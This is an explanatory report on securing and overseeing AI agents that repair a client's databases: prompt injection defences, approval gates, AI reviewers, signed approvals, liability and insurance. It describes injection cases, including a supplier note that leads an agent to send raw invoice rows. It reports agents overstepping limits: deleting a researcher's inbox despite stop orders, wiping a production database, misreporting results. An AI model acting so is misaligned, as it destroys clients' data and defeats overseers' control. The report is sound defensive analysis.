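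Some tickets ask for legitimate changes, such as a new delivery address. A rule that outside text may never cause a change would stop the agent from making them. The client can instead treat the shopper as the requester and limit the agent to what that shopper could do through their own account. An injected instruction could then affect that shopper's orders but nobody else's.

Another defence keeps outside text away from the model that has the tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a pattern proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model can use tools but never reads untrusted data, while a second reads that data but has no tools. The second model might return only an order number from the ticket, which ordinary software can check against the client's database. The paper's own system lets the second model use tools after reading untrusted text, but the labels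 restrict which ones.

### Who keeps the labels when two companies are involved

The provider normally runs the software that tracks labels, but it relies on the client to identify whether a ticket came from a shopper, a contractor or the client's head of finance. If the client's ticket system sends only the text, the provider has to guess or treat every ticket as untrusted. The two companies also need to agree on what each label permits. Zhou and Zhang write that a limit on who may receive data must still apply when agents and tools pass the data on.

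*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that verifying where material comes from could allow more precise rules. For example, an agent might have more freedom to follow a program's documentation if the program's authenticated maintainer has signed it. A client could also sign instructions from its authorised staff. The signature would prove who issued an instruction, but that person could still have pasted a stranger's text into it.

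The client can't see whether the provider enforces labels inside its agent. The client has more control if the agent runs in the client's environment and makes every outgoing connection through the client's network.

### What labels cost

After repairing the export, the agent may try to tell the shopper that three rows were missing. Its combined label is still $C=1$ because it has read the customer table, so the system blocks this harmless reply too. This is *label creep*, the spread of restrictive labels to more and more of an agent's work.

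*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study how the arrangement of agents affects label creep. In most of the experiments, each simulated job had 20 tool calls, and the researchers measured the share that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing all communication through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal arrangement. Agents that could communicate directly matched the ideal arrangement because sensitive labels didn't spread to intermediate agents.

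Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents was also effective. A provider could let only one agent read customer records while others handle the rest of the repair.

No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues call for *declassification*, which means removing a restriction when a rule allows it. For instance, the client could let the number of missing rows leave its systems, but not names. A hijacked agent might try to misuse such a rule, so the permitted output should be something software can check, such as a single number below 1,000.

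The simulation used no AI models and counted sensitive calls, some of which a real system would allow, so it doesn't show how many jobs would fail. The best published figures on completed tasks are still from AgentDojo, where strict controls blocked up to 30% of tasks when agents couldn't ask anyone for an exception. Letting agents ask would allow them to complete some of those tasks but would take up people's time.

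### Whether it matters that the flaw may be permanent

Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

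The claim that these attacks are impossible to prevent is stronger than the evidence for it. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the paper behind the claim is about users who persuade a model to break its rules, not about instructions hidden in outside material. The reader accepted that today's models may always confuse trusted and untrusted text, because they read both in one stream, but thought that models with a different design might not.

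A client can decide what to allow without settling this question. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He credited developers' training with making attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts were typical of future ones, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But they wouldn't be typical of a skilled attacker's attempts, and a single successful attack could leak a customer list, which the company couldn't undo.

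Supporters of enforced limits can accept the pessimists' premise and still argue that the effects of an attack can be limited. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their results and call for designs that restrict what agents can do and stop untrusted text from controlling their actions. The shopper's ticket supports this argument because the system blocked the email even though the model had been completely deceived.

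The bounds have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES, one of the label-based systems in the AgentDojo tests, doesn't cover leaks through an agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent closes a ticket immediately if a certain person is a customer and leaves it open if not. No private record leaves the system, but anyone who can see the ticket's status learns whether that person is a customer. Repeating this with other conditions could reveal much more.

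Labels also can't guarantee that the agent's account of its work is true. In the competition's email scenario, a rule could stop outside text from making the agent mark the deadline message as read. It would be much harder to stop the text from influencing the summary, because the user asked the agent to summarise that kind of material. A hijacked repair agent could also tell the client that a damaged table was fine. The client can check important results without the agent, for example by rerunning the nightly job and counting the rows.

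## Whether human approval is an effective gate

A client can't always tell whether a ticket has taken over the provider's agent, so it may want a person to approve the agent's serious actions. All three views on how to proceed rely on an *approval gate*, a point where an agent must stop until a named person or an independent check allows the next action. The six agencies want one before an agent deletes critical records, OpenAI wants one before an agent makes a new commitment, and Google DeepMind's researchers want agents to refer ambiguous requests to a person. A gate lowers an agent's maximum completed effect only if the person at the gate would refuse a harmful request.

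### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does in the nightly repair | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Agrees to the rebuild command just before it runs | A harmful command among many routine ones |
| Approving a plan | Agrees in advance that the agent will read the log, rebuild the test copy and rerun the job | A mistyped address, or a step the agent adds later |
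| Watching with power to stop | Follows the agent's commands on a screen and interrupts if something looks wrong | Damage that takes only seconds |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the record in the morning and reverses mistakes | Anything irreversible |

People seem to read plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to act. Some of the difference is unrelated to safety, since a developer may reject a plan just to get a different design. A plan also goes out of date when the agent learns something new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries when an agent changes its plan.

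Human monitoring is a weak safeguard against fast damage, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. An agent may also ignore instructions from the person monitoring it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop control therefore has to cut off the agent's access, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop.

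Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is suitable when the client can undo them. No one has to spend time on approvals while the agent works, and the reviewer can see what actually happened.

### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose the provider's agents take 2,000 actions a day, or 50 for each of its 40 clients, and a rule sends 5% of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 100 requests take five hours of a reviewer's day. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, one arrives every ten days. If the reviewer misses half of these, the average time between harmful approvals is

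$$\frac{1}{N q h m} = \frac{1}{2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.001 \times 0.5} = 20 \text{ days},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions a day, $q$ the share sent for approval, $h$ the share of requests that are harmful and $m$ the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses. With a miss rate of 10%, the interval would be 100 days. With a miss rate of 90%, it would be 11 days.

A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would make the right decision 99.9% of the time and let a harmful action through every ten days. The provider could hardly tell this reviewer from a careful one by their approval rates.

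The formula leaves out harmful actions that the rule never sends to the reviewer. Suppose the agents attempt one harmful action every eight days and the 5% rule picks out 80% of them. The reviewer then gets one harmful request every ten days, as before. A stricter rule would pick out more harmful actions but give the reviewer more work. The table uses invented figures to show the effect, first with a constant miss rate and then with one that rises as the reviewer gets busier.

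| Share sent for approval | Reviewer hours a day | Harmful actions picked out | Days between harmful actions, if the reviewer always misses half | Days between harmful actions, if the miss rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 10.7 | 12.3 (misses 30%) |
| 5% | 5 | 80% | 13.3 | 13.3 (misses 50%) |
| 20% | 20 | 95% | 15.2 | 9.9 (misses 80%) |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 16.0 | 8.4 (misses 95%) |

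Counting harmful actions that nobody reviewed shortens the interval at the 5% threshold from 20 days to 13.3 days. If the miss rate stays constant, more approval requests always make the client safer, but going from 5% to 20% takes 15 more hours a day and adds only two days to the interval. If overloaded reviewers miss more, sending everything for approval is barely better than having no reviewer.

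*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of people overseeing coding agents. Safety was highest when the system referred only some actions to a person, because each request used up the reviewer's attention and made them more likely to approve automatically. The paper did not study real reviewers, and the best threshold for referring actions depends on how quickly they tire.

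### How people approve in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are better evidence of how much they check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

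People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the share was over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. These experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may have grown tired of approval requests.

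Zhong and colleagues found that missing or poorly informed user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information; some cases involved both. One request asked only to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file.

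Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

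If the provider's reviewer did as badly, a harmful request would get through about every 12 days rather than every 20. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so a client's database administrator would probably be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that people review badly, because it published the results to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

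In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that an AI model referred to them. The third group first wrote standing rules that allowed, forbade or required approval for types of action, such as spending money.

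Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, compared with 53.9% in the AI-screened group and about 40% in the group with standing rules. In the AI-screened group, the AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, so a person had approved every one that ran. Participants who reviewed every action took about eight seconds per decision, far less than the three minutes in the provider's example.

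The standing rules did so badly because 114 of the 140 rules participants wrote were "ask me", which put off the decision. When the request came, these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control. However, Yan added some people to the third group after the initial random assignment, and some participants may have welcomed a lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

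Professional reviewers may become less careful too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each checked at least ten code changes from AI agents on GitHub, and reports that approval rose while scrutiny declined. The reviews came from real projects, so the result is more relevant to a provider than one from a laboratory task. But the agents may have improved over the same months, in which case some of the extra approvals were correct.

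*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Giving reviewers better displays or explanations doesn't always reduce it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a better display helped people find errors in agents' work faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. Other research it cites found that explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easier to check.

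### What a reviewer needs to see

Some harmful approval requests look harmless by themselves. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The reviewer can find the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and where the file's contents came from.

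The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
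| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers better information cut their approvals of harmful requests by more than half, although they also refused a few more legitimate ones. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The further gain from rearranging those facts could be due to chance, because the study was small. With the best version, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the study were harmful, and a reviewer who sees one harmful request in 1,000 has much less reason to stay alert.

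For the nightly repair, an informative request would give at least these details:

- Operation: delete every table in one database and rebuild it from sample data.
- Target: the database that identifies itself as the client's test copy, with its full address.
- Effect: 14 tables removed, none of which a live service is using.
- Recovery: a backup from 02:10, which the client last restored successfully in 12 minutes.
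- Reason: the client's original request, in the client's words.

Ordinary software should gather the facts for an approval request from the client's systems. If the agent writes the request, any mistake it has made, such as a wrong address, will appear there too, and an agent under an attacker's control could describe a deletion as a backup. OpenAI similarly recommends showing the effect, the affected resource and the destination, since a reviewer can learn very little from the name of a familiar service.

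### Tying an approval to one operation

Even an informative request gives no protection if the agent can then do something the reviewer didn't approve. It might change the address after the reviewer clicks "approve", or reuse the approval the following night. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents both.

It involves three parties. The agent asks for an operation, an *authoriser* approves it, and a *custodian*, a separate program that holds the credential, carries it out. Applied to the repair, the protocol works roughly as follows:

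1. The agent writes the proposed operation $o$ in a fixed format, for instance "rebuild the database at this address".
2. The custodian supplies a *freshness value* $r$, which it will accept only for this approval.
3. The authoriser reads the operation and signs it on a personal device. The signature covers $r$ and $H(o)$, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the operation:
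$$\text{approval} = \text{Sign}\big(H(o),\, r\big).$$
4. The custodian recalculates the fingerprint from the operation it is about to perform. If the fingerprint, the signature and the freshness value are all correct, it uses the credential and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent substitutes the address of the live orders, the fingerprint no longer matches. If it reuses the approval the next day, the freshness value is out of date. The agent never holds the credential, so an attacker who takes over the agent can only propose further operations, which people can refuse.

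Yu and colleagues prove that the design meets six of their seven security requirements under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the credential in the custodian's working memory, needs special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, but a person still has to read and sign every operation. The protocol guarantees that the custodian does what the person approved, which may still be harmful if the person didn't understand it. The fixed format also has to identify the actual database, not just give its name.

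### Asking less often

People check less carefully after many requests, so each unnecessary request makes later approvals less safe. But unnecessary requests are hard to avoid. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could neither see nor control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance.

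*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve users. The system first applies the user's standing rules. If no rule approves a call, it goes to a *permission assistant*, which can consult the user and may turn one answer into a broader rule. The researchers tested six assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. Users' input could greatly improve security, and AI help could reduce their mental effort, but no assistant was best in every situation. Yan adds that a rule that suited one case in these tests did not always suit a later one. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how much real people's attention would improve.

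Another approach is to predict what the person would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model trained on users' choices about sharing data, and concludes that it could substantially reduce the number of decisions people have to make. The system would still ask when its prediction was uncertain. This is harder for a service provider with 40 clients, because one client's past choices are poor evidence of what another would permit.

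Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions hold. A technician could approve "read these four logs" once, while each deletion would need a separate approval. A rebuild needs no advance approval if the client has already shown that it can reverse one.

### A second AI model as the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer AI reviewers in place of most human approvals in their coding agents. In Anthropic's version, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. A fast check flags any other action that looks dangerous, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged action. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't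 talk the reviewer into approving an action, and text in a malicious file doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

The measured error rates vary greatly with the test:

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
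| Anthropic's reviewer, outside test in 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, artificial prompt injection attempts | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, the reviewer took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

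Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test that produced the 81% figure. The test scenarios were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised, which is where this kind of reviewer is weakest. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. A vague request such as "fix the nightly job" leaves similar room for error, so the client's wording could affect how well an AI reviewer protects the client.

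OpenAI tested safety on partly artificial cases because its own staff's work contained too few dangerous ones. The error rates in the table are from Claw Times, which also reports a sample of 720 actions that, without the AI reviewer, would have interrupted a user. The reviewer rejected seven. Of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue in four and stopped to ask the user in three.

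Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. At that rate, the provider's 2,000 actions a day would produce about eight unnecessary blocks, far fewer than 100 approval requests. If the agents attempted a harmful action every eight days and the reviewer missed 17% of them, one would get through about every 47 days. If a person could overrule the reviewer and wrongly allowed half the harmful actions it blocked, one would get through about every 14 days. For the most serious actions, the reviewer's refusal should therefore stand unless someone who knows the system investigates.

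Adding human approval to an AI reviewer may catch little more, because people and AI models tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. An expert on the client's systems might add more, because that person would have information the model lacks.

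Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI says an AI reviewer should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. In the repair, the database should still reject the agent's credential, whatever the human or AI reviewer decides.

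### Whose employee approves

When the agent and the database belong to different companies, the knowledge needed to decide whether to approve an action is usually split between them. For example, when an agent asks to rebuild a client's test database, the provider's technician understands the command and how the agent tends to fail, while the client's staff know that their finance team keeps its only copy of a forecast there. Either could approve the rebuild without realising that it would erase the forecast.

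Authority is split too. Zhou and Zhang point out that limiting a reply to "yes" or "no" doesn't establish that the person answering is entitled to decide. The provider's technician can confirm that a command is technically correct, but only the client can agree to lose the data. For a serious action, the request could put a separate question to each of them:

- To the technician: does this command do only what the description says?
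- To the client's named owner of the database: does anyone need what it will remove?

Asking both the same general question would be less useful, since each could assume that the other had checked.

Sending requests to the clients also divides the provider's 100 daily requests into two or three per client. That is less than eight minutes' work a day for each, which should help people stay attentive. But each of the 40 clients now needs someone available at night, and a small client may have nobody who understands the request. That client could hire an independent adviser or allow consequential actions only during working hours. It would gain little by letting the provider approve its own agent's work, because the provider saves labour by approving.

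An approval may also arrive too late. Suppose the agent asks at 23:00 to rebuild the test copy, and the client's employee agrees at 07:00, after a developer has loaded a week's work into that database. The operation is still the one the employee saw, but it would now erase the developer's work. SUDP's freshness value would stop anyone from using the approval twice, but it would not prevent the first use after the database has changed.

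The client's server can guard against this:

1. It records the state of the database when the agent makes the request, for example the time of the last change.
2. It includes that state and an expiry time in the request that the employee approves.
3. Immediately before the rebuild, it checks both again and confirms that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
4. If anything relevant has changed, it rejects the approval and the agent must ask again.

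If nobody answers the approval request in time, the server should refuse the action. The job then stays broken until morning, which is usually a smaller loss than an unwanted deletion.

If the connection fails after the server accepts the command, the agent can't tell whether the rebuild happened. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when the agent tries again, so that the service can recognise a repeat. They warn that the agent may instead choose a different tool or split the job into parts, and the new requests would not match the old identifier. The agent should first check with the service whether the rebuild happened, and any new method should need a new approval.

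### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The design must allow the people responsible to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

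It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could comply through a combination of the four forms of oversight. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must usually confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

The duty depends on what the system is for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, controlling safety functions in critical infrastructure, and performing certain safety functions in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty would probably cover an agent that ranks applicants in a client's recruitment system, but not one that repairs a shop's test database.

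The duty was due to apply to most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A record of thousands of approvals would be poor evidence that oversight works, because a reviewer who never reads the requests produces the same record. The provider and its client could copy Anthropic's method to measure what share of harmful requests their reviewers miss. Once a day, the system would show the reviewer a fake dangerous request that runs nothing if approved. After 100 working days, the companies would have a rough estimate of that share. Real harmful requests, at one every ten days,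 would take almost three years to provide as many cases.

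## Who answers for what the agent does

Even the best-tested reviewers will miss some harmful actions. Someone then has to restore the data, explain the failure to customers or regulators, and bear the cost. If the client and the provider can't agree beforehand on who will do each of these, the client has a good reason to refuse the agent access.

Agreement is difficult because at least four companies may control part of the system:

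- The model developer trains the model and decides when to change or withdraw it.
- The agent supplier builds the software around the model and chooses its default settings.
- The service provider picks the agent, instructs it and usually holds its credentials.
- The client sets the permissions on its own systems and keeps the backups.

Suppose the repair agent deletes the live orders. The client had mistyped an address, and the model did not detect the error. The provider had given the agent a credential that was too broad, and the supplier's software ran the command without a preview. Each company can point out that the deletion also required someone else's mistake.

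The people who lose most may have had no control at all, like the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

### How duties divide in three arrangements

In its August guide for security chiefs, OpenAI holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for the outcome, but divides the work of controlling it according to who runs it. If a company runs an agent on its own infrastructure, the company manages the software, credentials and access rules, while the model developer processes whatever data the agent sends. If a supplier runs the agent, the supplier does much of the work of securing the service and isolating customers from one another, but the customer still decides who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval.

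The guide divides duties only between a company and its supplier. The last column below extends the same reasoning to a service provider.

| Duty | Client runs the agent | Supplier runs the agent | Service provider runs it in the client's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the software the agent runs on | Client | Supplier | Provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Client | Supplier | Provider |
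| Decide what the agent may reach | Client | Client | Client, though the provider can narrow it |
| Decide which actions need approval | Client | Client | Both |
| Explain a failure afterwards | Client, with help from the model developer | Mostly supplier | Neither can do it alone |

The third arrangement is the hardest to govern because the companies share two of the duties, and each may assume the other is handling them. A client that sets up its own gateway for the provider's agent also takes on the duty of maintaining it. OpenAI says that a connector the customer manages remains the customer's responsibility, even when an agent running elsewhere sends the requests.

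### What suppliers accept in their contracts

Suppliers' standard terms put most of the responsibility on their customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions of its agents, including a product called "dots", and for the content those agents share on their behalf. Customers must set clear instructions and limits, and provide oversight that suits the task. They are also responsible for any purchases an agent makes and must take up errors with the bank or payment company.

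OpenAI does promise business customers an *indemnity*, which covers certain claims that other people bring against them. The service terms describe cover for claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, which would not help a client whose orders had disappeared. Customers can lose the cover by switching off or ignoring safety features. For trial versions of its products, OpenAI offers no indemnity and doesn't promise that customers' content will be safe from loss or damage.

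Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* are similar for trial products. Anthropic warns that these products may be unsuitable for live systems, offers no indemnity, and limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is lower. Customers can also buy Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which adds a fifth company to the chain. Anthropic takes no responsibility for those companies' platforms.

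ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' contracts, describes a May 2026 version of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms. Under that version, neither side has to compensate the other for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, and total liability is capped at the last 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 81%, so a provider can't easily avoid them by choosing another supplier. Another ConductAtlas entry quotes a clause that requires customers to defend Anthropic against third-party claims about the data they supply or their breaches of its usage rules.

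Some hosting companies are adapting their terms too. In *Updates to legal terms*, Vercel says it has clarified who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool the customer has connected.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for terms like these. OpenAI can't see whether a client has given the wrong credential access to its live database, and a supplier that charges a few dollars for a job can't insure every database the job might touch. But the same terms apply when the cause of the damage is something only the supplier controls, such as a new model that behaves differently.

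### Whether the service provider is the "operator of record"

Business of Tech, which publishes commentary for managed service providers, argues that a provider becomes the "operator of record" when an agent acts under an identity the provider set up or governs. In another commentary, it says that suppliers are pushing liability onto whoever operates the agent, and that a provider which deploys agents before its contracts define who is responsible accepts "unpriced liability".

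The suppliers' terms support the second claim. They support the first only in part, because OpenAI's terms make its customer responsible, and the customer isn't always the company that configured the agent. There are two common cases:

- The provider has the account with OpenAI and uses its agent at 40 clients. OpenAI's terms then make the provider responsible for all 40.
- The client has the account, and the provider only sets up and supervises the agent. OpenAI's terms then make the client responsible, although the provider chose the instructions and permissions.

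In the second case the client will probably still blame the provider. OpenAI's terms can't settle that dispute, because they govern only OpenAI's relationship with its own customer. The outcome depends on the contract between client and provider and, in many legal systems, on whether the provider took reasonable care.

"Operator of record" is not an established legal category, and courts have so far applied older rules to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case concerned advice, not an agent changing records, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a provider to blame its agent.

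A supplier may be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a US federal judge let them pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The judge did not decide whether Workday had broken the law, but the ruling suggests that a supplier's contract with its customers doesn't protect it from claims by other people its software affects.

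Business of Tech is therefore right about the commercial risk, because an angry client will first call the provider that configured the agent. It is less reliable on the law. It also recommends that providers sell agent governance as a paid service, so its readers stand to profit from the warning.

### How a loss can end up with the client

Liability caps can leave a client bearing most of a loss. Suppose each of the provider's 40 clients pays it $60,000 a year, the provider pays a model developer $24,000 a year in total, and both contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees. Losing the live orders would cost a client $400,000, but the client could recover at most $60,000 from the provider, and the provider could recover at most $24,000 from the developer.

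| | One client loses its orders | All 40 lose them |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $400,000 | $16,000,000 |
| Most the provider owes its clients | $60,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Most the developer owes the provider | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Loss the clients keep | $340,000 | $13,600,000 |

In both columns, the clients bear 85% of the loss. The provider is much worse off in the second, because the total it owes grows with every client affected but the amount it can claim from the developer doesn't. If the developer's contract also excludes lost data, the provider may recover nothing. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce liability caps in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, but a client would have to prove either one.

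Sometimes the client is better able than the provider to prevent the loss. A database permission that only the client controls would have stopped this deletion. But if the provider's environment exposes one client's records to another, the client whose records were exposed could have done almost nothing to prevent it, and the same cap would apply. A fairer contract could set a low cap for harm that the client's own settings would have prevented and a higher one for failures inside the provider's systems, such as leaked credentials or mixed-up client data.

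### How insurers changed their policies in 2026

Insurance could cover some of the gap, but insurers spent 2026 narrowing what their general policies cover. For years most policies didn't mention AI, so companies and insurers were unsure whether it was covered. Fenwick, a law firm, says insurers are increasingly addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it, and compares this to what happened earlier with cyber risk.

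The main change came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms many insurers use. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims from other people. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI.

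Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model would qualify. According to Independent Agent, Verisk had already seen great interest from insurers and expected them to adopt the forms quickly. The exclusions are optional, so a provider has to read its own policy to find out whether it includes one.

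This change matters less for the deleted orders because standard general liability policies already define property damage as damage to tangible property and don't count electronic data as tangible. The exclusion would matter more if the agent controlled a factory's cooling system or published something false about a competitor.

Other policies may still cover the loss. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), an April commentary by the law firm Jones Day, says that privacy and data claims involving biometric technology may fall under cyber insurance or *technology errors-and-omissions* insurance, which covers technology companies against claims that their work was faulty. It adds that if an AI failure interrupts a business, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost income. Coverage depends on each policy's wording. Jones Day represents companies that claim on their policies, so it has reason to interpret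 them in favour of coverage.

A provider's policy also limits the total it will pay. If the provider in the example had $1 million of cover, that would easily pay the $60,000 owed to one client, but only 42% of the $2.4 million owed if all 40 clients lost their orders at once. A certificate of insurance is of little use to a client unless it shows the total limit, any AI exclusion, and whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims together.

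### The record that connects a person to an effect

A liability clause or an insurance policy is little use if nobody can establish what happened. OpenAI's guide recommends an audit record that connects the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and the effect. At a minimum, the record should also include the policy that applied, any approval, and whether a control allowed or blocked the action.

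For the nightly repair, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who began the task | The provider's technician, for the client's ticket 4417 | Provider |
| Which agent did it | Repair agent, with its software and model versions | Provider |
| Permission used | Token to read and rebuild the test copy until 02:00 | Client |
| Approval | The database's owner, at 23:40, for one rebuild | Client |
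| Action | Rebuild request at 01:14 | Both |
| Effect | 14 tables replaced, nightly job completed at 01:31 | Client |

Evidence about an agent's actions comes from three sources. A gateway that checks requests can show what the agent tried to do and with what authority. Monitoring software on the agent's computer shows the agent's state at the time, and the software around the model can help explain why it acted. When the agent's provider and the client are separate companies, the client typically controls only the gateway, so it can see what the agent tried to do but needs the provider's records to help explain why.

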